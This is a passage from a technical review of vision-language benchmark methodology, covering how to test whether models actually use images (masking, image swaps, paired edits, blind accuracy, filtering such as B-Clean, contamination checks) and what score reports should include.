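On AMBER, where models describe pictures freely, partial damage also had a limited effect. The paper concludes that accuracy on these benchmarks is a poor guide to whether a model uses fine detail. That is plausible, but blacking out half a photograph often leaves the object visible in the other half. A similar doubt applies to another of the paper's tests. Deleting 75% of the image encoder's vectors lowered the POPE scores of two of the models by only about three points, but the encoder had already mixed information from across the picture, so the remaining vectors could still contain information about the missing parts. The builder has to change a particular detail to find out whether it matters.

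### Three ways to change the picture

The simplest test covers the part of the image that shows the answer. For "What colour are the bananas?", the builder puts a grey rectangle over the whole bunch, large enough to hide its outline. A model that answered "green" should then guess or say that it can't tell. In a control copy, the builder covers some wall tiles with a rectangle of the same size instead. If the model stops answering "green" there too, it is reacting to the rectangle rather than to the loss of the bananas.

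A swap test keeps the question and options but replaces the picture with a similar one that has a different correct answer. For "Is the kettle to the left or the right of the bananas?", the builder can mirror the photograph, which changes the correct answer from "left" to "right" without an image editor. A model that answers "left" both times isn't using the objects' positions. Mirroring doesn't change the answer to most other questions, so they need an edited photograph or a second one.

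A mismatch test pairs a question with an unrelated image, such as "What is the kettle standing on?" with a photograph of a bicycle, and includes the option "The picture does not show this". *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a video benchmark, used this design for half of its training examples, pairing each question with frames from an unrelated clip. The right answer was that the visual evidence was insufficient. In a benchmark, the extra option should also appear with the matching picture, and a model should have to get both versions right. Otherwise, it could score well by always choosing that option. This is the coarsest of the tests, because a model can pass by detecting that there is no kettle, even if it cannot tell whether a kettle is standing on a tea towel or a cork mat.

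### Covering or replacing the object

*Seeing without Looking* applied the first two tests to the 149 questions in its POPE sample whose correct answer was "yes". Software located the object in each photograph. The researchers then blacked out the object's exact shape or a box around it, or had Gemini 3 replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often the models still said the object was there.

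| Model | Normal | Outline covered | Box covered | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Molmo-7B | 94% | 67% | 46% | not reported |

Blacking out only the object's exact shape is a weak test, because a black shape with a spout and a handle still looks like a kettle. A box hides the shape, but "yes" can still be a sensible guess about what is behind it. Replacing the object with something else gives the model evidence against "yes". Qwen3-VL-8B said "yes" 84% of the time when a box hid the object, but only 34% when something else replaced it. It relied on the rest of the scene when the object was hidden, but often switched to "no" when the picture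 showed something else there. LLaVA's 63% is harder to justify, unless many of the photographs contained a second example of the object.

The paper also measured the decision margin, log p(yes) − log p(no), which is positive when the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". Covering or replacing the object lowered the margin even where the answer stayed the same, so the models were sensitive to the change. But the margins stayed well above those in the "no image" condition, which suggests that the rest of the scene made "yes" more likely.

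Offering "unknown" as an answer was not a reliable way to detect missing evidence. With no image, six of the seven models never chose it. Under heavy noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81% of the time and Gemma 78%, but three others chose it at most 1% of the time.

### What the Visual Insensitivity Gap measures

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, reports a much larger effect. Zhang blurred the region that each question was about and tested six models on POPE and two other benchmarks, MMVP and HallusionBench. For 40–97% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark, the output hardly changed. The measure compares the model's probabilities for the first token (a word or part of one) of its answer:

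visual sensitivity = KL(probabilities with the original picture ‖ probabilities with the region blurred)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Zhang counts a question as insensitive if the KL divergence is below 0.05. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", a fall in the probability of "yes" from 90% to 79% gives 0.043. A fall from 55% to 45% gives 0.020, even though the more likely answer changes from "yes" to "no". Both values are below the limit, so it is wrong to describe the 97% as questions with no measurable change in output.

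The 97% insensitivity rate is also the top of a wide range. Insensitivity was usually highest on HallusionBench, which includes many charts and diagrams, where blurring one region may leave the relevant information intact. The average on POPE was 42%, and some of that may come from badly placed blurs. About half of POPE's questions ask about an object that isn't in the photograph, but the detector found a region to blur for more than 97% of Zhang's POPE questions, so it must have marked something else for most of the absent objects. Blurring an unrelated object, such as a chair when the question is "Is there a spoon?", should not change the answer.

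Zhang also blurred whole pictures for 200 questions. Only 6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's outputs then stayed below the limit, compared with 41.5% when the blur was local. The model was clearly using the pictures, but this result doesn't show whether the local blurs covered the right parts.

The six models tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40, where 1 would mean an identical order. Zhang concludes that insensitivity is a property of the questions and not of the models. But a correlation of 0.40 is low enough that the models could still differ considerably. Part of the agreement could also come from the blurs. The same procedure chose the blurred region for every model, so a misplaced blur would make all six look insensitive.

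### Scoring pairs as a unit

Paired images avoid some of these problems because each picture has its own right answer. In *Yin and Yang* (2015), people edited clipart scenes to flip the answer to a yes/no question. Goyal and colleagues couldn't edit photographs that way for the balanced pairs of VQA v2, described earlier, so workers chose each second photograph from 24 similar ones. They found none suitable for 22% of the questions. Ten other people then answered the question for each chosen photograph, and in about 9% of cases their most common answer matched the original one, which meant the new photograph hadn't changed the answer.

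Pairing questions does little to penalize guessing if the benchmark scores each question separately. A model that always answers "yes" still gets half the questions right in pairs with opposite answers. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) therefore also scored pairs of clipart scenes, giving credit only if the model answered correctly for both. A model given only the text gives the same answer for both scenes, so it scores zero on this measure.

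A guesser that picks at random can do better than that. If it says "yes" with probability p, independently for each picture, it gets both pictures right with probability p(1 − p), which peaks at 25% when p = 0.5. More options don't raise this maximum. A guesser that picks among four options with equal probability scores 6.25%, but one that picks only between the two plausible answers can still reach 25%.

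Goyal and colleagues found that one of the stronger models of the time answered correctly for both pictures in 13.5% of image pairs and gave the same answer for both in 59.9%. After training on the balanced data, it answered correctly for both in 17.7% of pairs and gave the same answer in 49.4%.

### NaturalBench

*NaturalBench* (2024) automated most of the work of making pairs. It used CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that match images with text, to find pairs of photographs whose human-written captions the models mixed up, since such photographs tend to look alike. ChatGPT then used both captions to write one question with the answer "yes" for the first photograph and "no" for the second, and another with the answers reversed. Two people answered each question from the photograph, and the benchmark kept it only if they agreed on the right answer. They rejected, for example, a question about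 a motorcyclist's red and white uniform because the answer was "yes" for both photographs.

Each group thus has two photographs and two questions, which makes four answers. Random guessing gets all four right 6.25% of the time. The last column below isn't in the paper but follows from its figures. Each question has two options, and the right answer is different for each photograph, so a model that gets exactly one photograph right must have given the same answer to both. The share of repeated answers is therefore twice the difference between the first two columns.

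| | Single answers right | Both pictures right | All four right | Same answer to both pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% | 6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% | 34% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9% | 39.6% | 14.8% | 59% |

A model that gives the same answer for both photographs may still be using them. *NaturalBench* also compared the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to each answer, and adjusted the threshold between them so that the model's answers to the two photographs had to differ. The share of pairs with both answers right rose from 65% to 94%. GPT-4o usually gave "yes" a higher probability for the photograph where it was correct, but a bias toward one answer outweighed the difference. The adjustment relies on knowing that the answers must differ, so the 94% helps diagnose the bias but isn't a fair score.

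GPT-3.5, trained on half of *NaturalBench* without the photographs, scored no better than chance on groups in the other half. However, the pairs of photographs can't show which detail a model used, because two natural photographs usually differ in many ways. If one shows a kettle on a stove and the other a kettle on a picnic table, a model can answer "Is the kettle on a stove?" by telling a kitchen from a garden.

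### Making pairs by editing

Editing the image isolates the relevant detail better. To create training data, *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) had a model choose a wrong option that a single local edit could make correct, and write the instruction for that edit. An automated image editor completed 4,396 of 5,079 edits (86.6%) in about 17 hours, for 643 yuan (roughly $90). The method would also suit benchmarks, because the correct answer changes while the question and options stay the same.

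An edit can fail or change something else in the image, so it needs checking. *SafetyPairs* (2025) generates about five yes/no questions for each edit, covering both what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. It rejects the edit if a vision-language model gives an unexpected answer to any of them. But the checking model may make the same mistakes as the models under test, so a person should also look at the pairs. The shared question may also not fit the edited image. *ReactBench* (2026) instructs its question-writing model to confirm that the old and new attributes both answer the same question, and to revise them if they don't.

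For harder material, people can decide what to edit. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) describes VS-Bench, a set of 800 pairs based on problems from three mathematics benchmarks and MMMU-Pro. Annotators identified the element that determines each answer, specified a change to it and refined the edited image until it was right.

The same idea can test which moments of a video a model uses, as well as which regions of an image. *TwinPast* (2026) has 350 pairs of videos that start differently but end with at least five seconds of identical footage. A model that receives only the last four seconds can't tell the two videos apart.

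Editing also gives the model a clue to the answer. If the original bananas are always yellow and the edited ones always green, a model can learn to spot signs of editing and choose the unusual answer when it finds them, which would make it correct on both pictures in each pair. The builder can prevent this by running both pictures through the editor, and by making some edits that turn an unusual picture into an ordinary one.

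### Why an answer stays the same

An unchanged answer can have several causes, and a person who looks at the altered picture can help separate them.

| Cause | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| The question is easy to guess | The model gives the same answer without any image |
| The evidence appears twice | A person can still find the answer elsewhere in the picture or text |
| The mask is in the wrong place | A person can still see the detail that the mask should hide |
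| The model ignores the detail | A person's answer changes, but the model's doesn't, even after a swap |

The first three are faults in the question or the test, not in the model. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* classed 15 of its 286 exam questions (5.2%) as reliably answerable from the text, with images that might only illustrate or repeat it. Covering those images should not change the answers. In Zhang's results for Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, the least sensitive fifth of questions had an error rate of only 10.5%. On MMVP, the least sensitive fifth had a lower error rate than the most sensitive fifth (15% against 25%). Insensitivity alone is therefore a poor sign that an answer is wrong.

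The table's last row covers both a model that fails to see the detail and one that sees it but answers according to its expectations. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tried to separate these two cases with pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, such as a bird with an unusual number of wings. They first checked that models could answer the question for the ordinary picture, then sorted the answers for the altered one into correct, biased (what is usually true) and other. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 46.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 70.7% to 46.6%. The prompts reminded the models of what is usually true, so the drops are probably larger than they would be without the reminder.

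They then added enlarged or outlined views of the altered part. Crops and enlargements helped GPT-5 and Claude, which suggests that these models had partly failed to find or see the detail. Several open models improved little or did worse, so poor visibility can't have been the main problem for those models.

A model may also repeat what it has already written. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) changed the picture partway through a model's reasoning and recomputed everything from the new picture, so the model had full access to it. Performance still fell as the earlier reasoning got longer, most sharply in models built to reason at length. An ordinary swap test should therefore use a new conversation for each picture.

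### Evidence from inside the model

Zhang also looked for the blur in the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. A probe, a small classifier trained on these activations, distinguished blurred pictures from clean ones with 72–79% accuracy on 83 pictures where Qwen3-VL-8B had been insensitive. The models' most likely first token changed for only 2–11% of the same pictures. Zhang concludes that the image encoder captures the change but the language model doesn't use it.

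That doesn't follow from these figures alone, because a person can notice that a kettle is blurred and still be certain it is a kettle. Zhang also subtracts the second percentage from the first to get a gap of 66–71 points, but a probe guessing at random would be right half the time and still produce a gap of about 39–48 points. Zhang acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show where in the language model the information is lost.

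In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) studied answers that appear not to depend on the image. They labelled an answer a "mirage" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and a non-mirage if the model, given no image, said it couldn't answer. To keep the wording of the questions from giving away the label, they compared paraphrases of the same question that led to different labels. Probes on the activations passed between layers predicted the label correctly 65–75% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 57–72% for Qwen3-VL-32B, depending on the benchmark. A classifier that used only the text of the responses was correct 58–67% and 45–59% of the time, respectively.

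Their labels can't distinguish between the causes in the table above. An answer counts as a mirage even if the model read the image carefully, as long as it would have guessed the same answer without it. Another set of probes, which used the difference between activations with and without the image, reached 71–97%. But the non-mirage label depends on the model declining to answer without the image, so those probes may largely have detected the refusal.

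Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text. In the other, it forms a false internal picture and answers from that. Their evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of short radiology questions whose text gives little help. For Ovis, the question text made the right answer about 3.3 times as likely on MMMU-Pro, but about a third less likely on VQA-RAD. They present this as a hypothesis and say that their labels are rough and their results only correlational.

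Changing the activations is a more direct test than reading them. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) replaces the values that a model has stored for one picture with those from another, and leaves the values for the text alone. As a control, replacing them with values from the same picture left all 59 replies it checked identical, so the procedure itself did no damage. A second control recolours an object that has no bearing on the answer. The method creates a mixture that wouldn't occur in normal use, because the stored text values still reflect the first picture. Benchmark builders can apply both controls to the pictures themselves, without access to activations, by sending the same picture twice and by making an edit that shouldn't matter. If the answer changes as often in these controls as when the relevant detail changes, the test hasn't shown that the detail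 made a difference.

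## How text-answerable questions change model scores and rankings

Most people who use a benchmark see only the scores and ranking, and never test whether the questions need the image. Text-answerable questions raise the scores of nearly all models, but they change the ranking only if some models are better than others at answering without the image.

### Blind scores on widely used benchmarks

*MMGist* measured the blind accuracy of five models from different companies, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 18 benchmarks, with eight attempts at each question. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. The table gives the blind accuracy of three stronger models on other benchmarks, calculated from counts that Asadi and colleagues published.

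| Benchmark | Who wrote the questions | Chance level | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, four-option version | People | about 25% | 47.9% | 49.6% | 44.6% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Mainly people | 20% | 43.9% | 49.2% | 37.9% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Biologists, with rewriting by models | about 22% | 43.8% | 44.9% | 32.1% |

High blind scores also occur on benchmarks whose questions were written by people, such as AI2D and MMMU. Models wrote the questions in KAIROS, where roughly 70% of the draft questions could be answered without the video, compared with about 13% of those in the finished set. The benchmarks differ in subject, format and filtering, so these figures can't show whether people or models write more guessable questions.

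Blind results for the stronger models released by late 2026 mostly come from other benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 35% and 56% blind on the ten video benchmarks compared earlier. In the blind test from the first section, GPT-6 Astra passed only 4 of 522 tasks on all three attempts. A benchmark builder therefore can't assume that blind scores will be as high on every benchmark as on MMMU, or that a newer model will always guess better.

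*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, which cleaned 33 datasets to make a collection called DatBench, removed 72.07% of the questions in its "general" category because models could answer them without the image. This much-quoted figure mostly reflects VQA v2, a balanced dataset that crowd workers wrote in 2016, which supplied 97% of the category. The paper removed a VQA v2 question if just one of 27 models answered it correctly without the image. Many of the answers are "yes" or "no", so at least one model is likely to be right by chance. The 72% is therefore an upper estimate for one old dataset, not the share of general visual questions that a typical model can answer without the image.

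The removal rates for the other categories were 48% for charts and for mathematics, 43% for text in photographs, 42% for counting, 40% for documents, 28% for locating objects, 19% for spatial reasoning and 16% for diagrams and tables. They aren't directly comparable, because the number of models needed to remove a question ranged from one to eight.

### Why the ratio of blind to normal accuracy misleads

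The models that Asadi and colleagues tested kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images, averaged over six benchmarks, two of which use video. Much of this retained accuracy can come from guessing, so the figure doesn't measure how much of a model's performance is independent of vision. On four-option questions, a model that scores 70% with the images and guesses at random without them keeps 25/70, or 36%, of its accuracy.

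The effect is larger for yes/no questions, where the same model would keep 50/70, or 71%, of its score by guessing at random. One of the six benchmarks, the radiology set VQA-RAD, had only yes/no questions in the version Asadi and colleagues used. They report that medical benchmarks had the highest ratios, and attribute this partly to medical answers being statistically predictable. But VQA-RAD's yes/no format would produce a high ratio even if the text gave no help.

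Subtracting chance from both scores, as in the first section, changes which benchmarks look worst. These results from *Same Reward, Different Skills* are for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions.

| Benchmark | With image | Blind | Chance | Ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 50.6% | 41.3% | 26.3% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMVP | 66.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
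| MathVista | 72.5% | 51.2% | 33.2% | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 0.47 | −0.03 |

MMVP, which has two options per question, looks worse than MathVista before the correction and better after it. The corrected ratio should be reported with an interval, because it becomes unstable when accuracy with the image is close to chance. With only 300 questions, MMVP's ratio could be from −0.42 to 0.34. The corrected ratio also depends on choosing the right chance level. On HallusionBench, which mostly asks yes/no questions, the ratio is 0.79 with chance set to zero and −0.26 with chance set to 50%.

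### Comparing the measures on the same results

Multimodal gain doesn't need the chance level subtracted, because it cancels out when the score without the image is subtracted from the score with it. But lucky guesses still make the gain smaller than the difference between the shares of answers the model knows with and without the image. Using the earlier estimate of known answers, that difference is gain / (1 − c), where c is the chance level. A gain of 20 points then corresponds to 20 more known answers per hundred free-form questions, 27 with four options and 40 with two. This chance-corrected gain is better for comparing benchmarks with different formats.

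The table applies all four measures to MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options per question.

| Model | With image | Blind | Gain | Corrected gain | Ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 21.7 points | 27.1 points | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 16.7 points | 20.9 points | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 39.9 points | 49.9 points | 0.49 | 0.31 |

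GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score almost the same with the images, but the images raise GPT-5.1's score by 5 points more. Gemini 3 Pro gains far more than either, though part of that gain may come from declining to answer when there is no image, which lowers its score without images.

On MedXpertQA-MM, adding the images raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 39.9 points, more than its blind accuracy (its accuracy without the images) of 37.9%. On MicroVQA, the gain was 36.7 points and the blind accuracy 32.1%. These figures come from Asadi and colleagues' own counts, but they contradict the paper's claim that blind accuracy was higher than the gain from the images for every model and benchmark. The counts may come from a different run than the one behind the claim.

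A small gain can also mean that a model is bad at using the images. In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, the average gain on spatial reasoning was only 14.9 points, and the paper concludes that models rely heavily on text there. But the filter had removed fewer spatial questions than almost any other kind. GLM-4.1V-9B, the paper's strongest model in that category, also scored only 25.9% on the original questions with the images, so the images could have added little accuracy. Reporting the gain without the scores with and without images would hide this low accuracy.

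### What contamination does to these measures

MMStar's leakage measure compares a vision-language model's accuracy without images to that of its underlying language model, so it doesn't measure how many questions can be answered from text alone. A benchmark made entirely of such questions would show no leakage if both models answered them all correctly.

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, tested a version of this measure on models they had deliberately contaminated. They trained two open models on MMStar's questions and images for one to three passes and compared each model's blind accuracy before and after. They also made altered copies of the images in which a different option was correct. An image generator redrew each picture from a new description while keeping its outlines. People then discarded the copies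 that didn't clearly show the new answer, which left about a third of MMStar's questions. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B after three passes.

| Training on the test questions | With images | Blind | Gain | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 19.4% | 18.4 points | 69.3% |
| Small set of added weights | 54.3% | 30.5% | 23.8 points | 38.2% |
| Whole language model and its link to the image encoder | 50.7% | 8.7% | 42.0 points | 37.0% |

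The leakage measure detects contamination in the second model, whose blind accuracy rose by 11 points. It misses it in the third, whose blind accuracy fell well below chance, perhaps because the model no longer gave usable answers without an image. The multimodal gain more than doubled, which is even more misleading. A model that has memorised which answer goes with which picture needs the picture to recall the answer, so a large gain is no evidence against contamination.

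The altered images revealed the contamination in both models. The clean model scored higher on them than on the originals, but the contaminated models scored much lower on them than the clean model did. After three training passes, Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 62.0% to 99.0% on the original questions but scored only 56.0% on the altered ones, where the clean model had scored 78.2%. Accidental contamination would probably have a weaker effect, since a few test questions would be scattered among millions of other examples. Still, a single pass over the test set with a small set of added weights raised Qwen's score by 16 points.

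Benchmarks overlap with training data often enough for this to matter. In the comparison with large training sets described earlier, Yang and colleagues found very close matches for up to 84.46% of a benchmark's pictures. A close match doesn't show that a model has learned the benchmark's questions, but it does mean the pictures may not be new to the model.

### Removing everything the models answered blind

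Asadi and colleagues also proposed a way to clean an existing benchmark, called B-Clean. Each model in the comparison first answers every question without the image. B-Clean then removes any question that at least one model got right and ranks the models on the rest with the images restored. Using GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, they removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
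|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The fall on MicroVQA is the most striking. On the questions left after filtering, GPT-5.1 scored below 20% even with the images, which is worse than random guessing because each question has at most five options. The published figures imply that it scored about 75% on the 802 questions that the filter removed.

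The filter penalises the models that take part in it, as in KAIROS, but more heavily, because it keeps only questions that all of them answered incorrectly without the image. GPT-5.1's score therefore does not show that it can extract almost no information from microscope images.

Filtering out the questions a model answers correctly without the image can lower its score even when no question is text-answerable. For example, a benchmark might have 1,000 five-option questions that all need their images. A model reads the answer from the image on 40% of them and otherwise repeats the guess it would make without the image, which is right one time in five. It scores 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 52%. The filter then removes the 200 questions on which the model's blind guess is right. On the remaining 800, the model still reads 40% of the answers, but its guesses on the rest are all wrong, so its score drops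 12 points to 40%. A model that always repeats its blind guess would drop from 20% to zero.

Other effects probably added to the fall. A blind filter tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, as the earlier example showed, and the remaining questions may also have images that are harder to read. The data don't show how much each effect contributed. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't used in the cleaning.

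They do consider the cleaned scores a fair comparison among the models that took part, but this is doubtful when some of those models refuse to answer. If a model declines every question in the blind test, the filter removes none of its lucky guesses, and it can still benefit from them when it has the images but can't read them. A model that answered every blind question has lost that benefit. Gemini 3 Pro had the fewest right answers in the blind test and the highest cleaned score on all three benchmarks. It also had the highest original scores, so this may reflect better vision, but if it refused more often than the other models, the filter would have favoured it either way.

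The simplest remedy is to filter with models that won't appear in the ranking. They should come from different developers than the ranked models, since related models tend to make the same guesses. Shared guesses can still lower every model's score, but no model loses points because of its own answers in the blind test. Deleting a question only when most of the filtering models get it right would also keep many good questions, as calculated earlier.

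If the only strong models available are the ones being ranked, the builder can filter the questions for each model using only the other models' answers. Each model is then scored on a slightly different set of questions, so the builder should also compare the models on the full benchmark.

### When rankings change

If text-answerable questions raised every score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. It changes when a model's advantage on those questions differs from its advantage on the others. Suppose a benchmark has 400 text-answerable questions and 600 that need the image:

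| | Text-answerable questions right | Other questions right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 360 of 400 (90%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 66% |
| Model B | 240 of 400 (60%) | 390 of 600 (65%) | 63% |

Model A leads overall because it has more general knowledge, but B is 15 points better on the questions that need the image.

The cleaned benchmarks of Asadi and colleagues are weaker evidence of such a reversal than the paper suggests. Rankings changed on two of the three, and in both cases only second and third place swapped. After cleaning, Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points on MMMU-Pro, and GPT-5.1 led by 2.0 points on MedXpertQA-MM. These two cleaned sets have only 428 and 514 questions, so each score has a margin of error of more than four points, and either order could be due to chance. It is more informative that GPT-5.1 lost its original 8-point lead on MMMU-Pro. The model was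 about 11 points ahead on the questions that the filter removed.

*MMGist* compared many more models and found that their rankings changed very little. It ranked 27 models on the original pool of 23,250 questions and again on the 7,262 that passed all its filters. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.98, the top four models kept their places, and 21 models moved by at most one place. GPT-5 fell from fifth to eighth, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 18th to 22nd.

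That correlation is high partly because the models vary so widely in performance. Their original scores ran from 39.7% to 77.3%, and almost any reasonable set of questions would put most of them in the same order. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* makes the same point about its own models, noting that even small random samples of questions preserved their overall order. A correlation of 0.98 therefore gives little assurance to a developer choosing between two models that score a few points apart.

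In the paper's results, removing text-answerable and faulty questions reversed the ranking of two models. On the original general questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 78.6% and the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 70.3%. On the questions that remained, the smaller model scored 59.8% and the larger one 62.1%. Both models were used in the filtering, so the exact difference isn't reliable, but the smaller model's 8-point lead clearly depended on which questions were in the test.

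*MMGist* also reports that the average score fell by 20.3 points and that the benchmark became 78% better at telling models apart. Removing text-answerable questions can't explain the whole fall, because *MMGist* also removed easy questions. The 78% is the rise in the coefficient of variation, which is the spread of the scores divided by their average. The average fell by a third, which alone would raise the coefficient by about half. Measured in points, the spread grew by about 20%.

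The filtering lowered scores more in some subjects than in others. The average score fell from 72.9% to 40.3% on expert knowledge, but only from 31.1% to 22.5% on visual logic. In an overall score that combines the two, expert knowledge therefore counts for more before the filtering than after it.

### How many questions show no gain by chance

A benchmark builder can also count the questions on which the image made no difference. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) did this for MMStar in October 2026, in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*. They ran InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and GPT-5 nano on all 1,500 questions with and without the images. On 303 questions (20.2%), the same number of models answered correctly with the image as without it.

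Many such matches happen by chance. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly with the images and 25% without them, and the two results are independent, it will be right both times on 15% of questions and wrong both times on 30%. The image then appears to make no difference on 45% of questions.

Degtiarev and colleagues estimated the chance rate with a permutation test:

1. Keep each question's results with the image in place.
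2. Shuffle the blind results among the questions, moving the results of all three models together.
3. Count how many questions now have the same number of right answers in both conditions.
4. Repeat 999 times and compare the average with the real count.

Shuffling leaves each model's overall scores unchanged. It moves the models' results together, so it also preserves their tendency to be right on the same questions. It breaks only the link between a question's blind result and its result with the image. The average after shuffling was 17.0%, so the real figure exceeded chance by 3.2 percentage points. None of the 999 shuffles produced a count as high as the real one.

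Even those 3.2 points don't measure how many questions can be answered from the text alone. On 164 of the 303 questions, all three models were wrong both with and without the image, which often happens when a question is very hard or its answer key is wrong. All three answered correctly without the image on only 26 questions. The excess was largest in mathematics (6.6 points) and in science and technology (7.5 points), where knowledge could replace the image, but those subjects also contain many hard problems.

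This result also depends on which models were tested. GPT-5 nano gave no readable option for 67.5% of the questions without images, and the audit counted those replies as wrong. All three models therefore could not be right on those questions, so the count of 26 is probably too low. Without GPT-5 nano, 34.4% of questions showed no gain, against 26.7% expected by chance. These results fit the earlier finding that MMStar leaks much less than MMMU, but a stronger model that answers every question without the image would give a better estimate of the remaining leakage.

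The permutation test takes little work after the blind run because it uses only saved results. It is not a substitute for reading the flagged questions, because on HallusionBench the gain on individual questions was no better than chance at separating questions designed to need the image from the rest.

### Higher scores from training without images

Text-answerable questions can also mislead people about what a model has learned. When training on visual problems raises a vision-language model's score on similar test problems, developers often conclude that the model has become better at seeing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* tested this conclusion in October 2026 by repeating the training without any visual information.

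The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at each problem and training makes the correct ones more likely. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was trained on 1,288 geometry problems from Geometry3K. One version was trained with the diagrams, one with captions instead, one with nothing in their place, and one with a plain grey picture for every problem. All four were then tested on 601 new problems with the real diagrams. The model had scored 17.5% before training.

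| Received in training | Rise in test score | Share of the rise with diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Diagrams | 23.8 points | 100% |
| Captions | 17.1 points | 72% |
| Nothing | 13.7 points | 57% |
| Grey pictures | 12.5 points | 52% |

These are averages over three runs. In a single comparison with the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, training on grey pictures produced 78% of the rise (interval 64% to 92%).

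The models still needed the diagrams during the test, since none of the four improved by more than 5 points without them. In the earlier video experiment, by contrast, a model that couldn't see the test videos could achieve most of the improvement. Here the models had become better at solving problems with the visual information they could already extract. Learning the expected answer format can't explain most of this improvement, because the two versions trained without visual information kept 51–54% of the rise on problems where the original model had already given a readable answer.

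In separate tests, the models became better at reading the value of a point marked by an arrow, and they improved nearly as much when trained with grey pictures (13.8 points) as with diagrams (14.3 points). Even the model trained with diagrams hardly improved at finding a point by its name. In two longer runs, which also trained the image encoder, accuracy at finding named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%, even though the geometry score rose to about 44–45%.

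Training can improve a model's vision when the problems require the model to use the image. The paper also made coordinate plots with questions such as "what is the x-coordinate of the lowest point?" and trained the 7-billion-parameter model on them. On new and more crowded plots, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and to 87.5% after 100. Training on grey pictures for 30 steps produced essentially no improvement. When the training prompts also included a caption of each plot, the improvement after 30 steps was nearly two thirds smaller, although the model had the same pictures. A training set full of text-answerable questions may therefore teach a model less about using images, even when every question comes with an image.

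### What a score report should state

A reader can't judge a score without knowing how the benchmark's makers tested and filtered it. For each model, the report should give at least:

- its accuracy with the images and without them, from runs with the same prompt, options and settings
- the chance level and the number of questions
- the share of refusals and unreadable replies in each run
- the multimodal gain, with a confidence interval
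- whether the model trained on the benchmark's public training set or on questions from the same pipeline

The interval for the gain has to use the results for individual questions, because the runs with and without images share the same questions. If adding the image corrected b of n answers and made c wrong, the standard error of the gain is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. For example, if images corrected 300 of 1,000 answers and made 50 wrong, the gain is 25 points with a standard error of 1.7 points, so the 95% interval is about 22 to 28 points. The same formula works for comparing two models on the same questions, where b counts the questions only the first model got right and c counts those only the second got right. If the interval for the difference between the models includes zero, the report should describe them as tied.

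Benchmark makers should say who or what wrote the questions, answers and options, and which models filtered them. They should mark any ranked model that helped write or filter them. They should also publish the score of a trained guesser and each question's blind results.

If the full and filtered sets produce different rankings, the report should give both rankings with uncertainty intervals. For a benchmark of detailed perception, it should also include the caption test results.

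A developer who claims that training improved a model's vision should also train a second copy without images for the same number of steps, then test both copies with images. The difference between the two copies' gains is the part of the improvement that the training images can account for.
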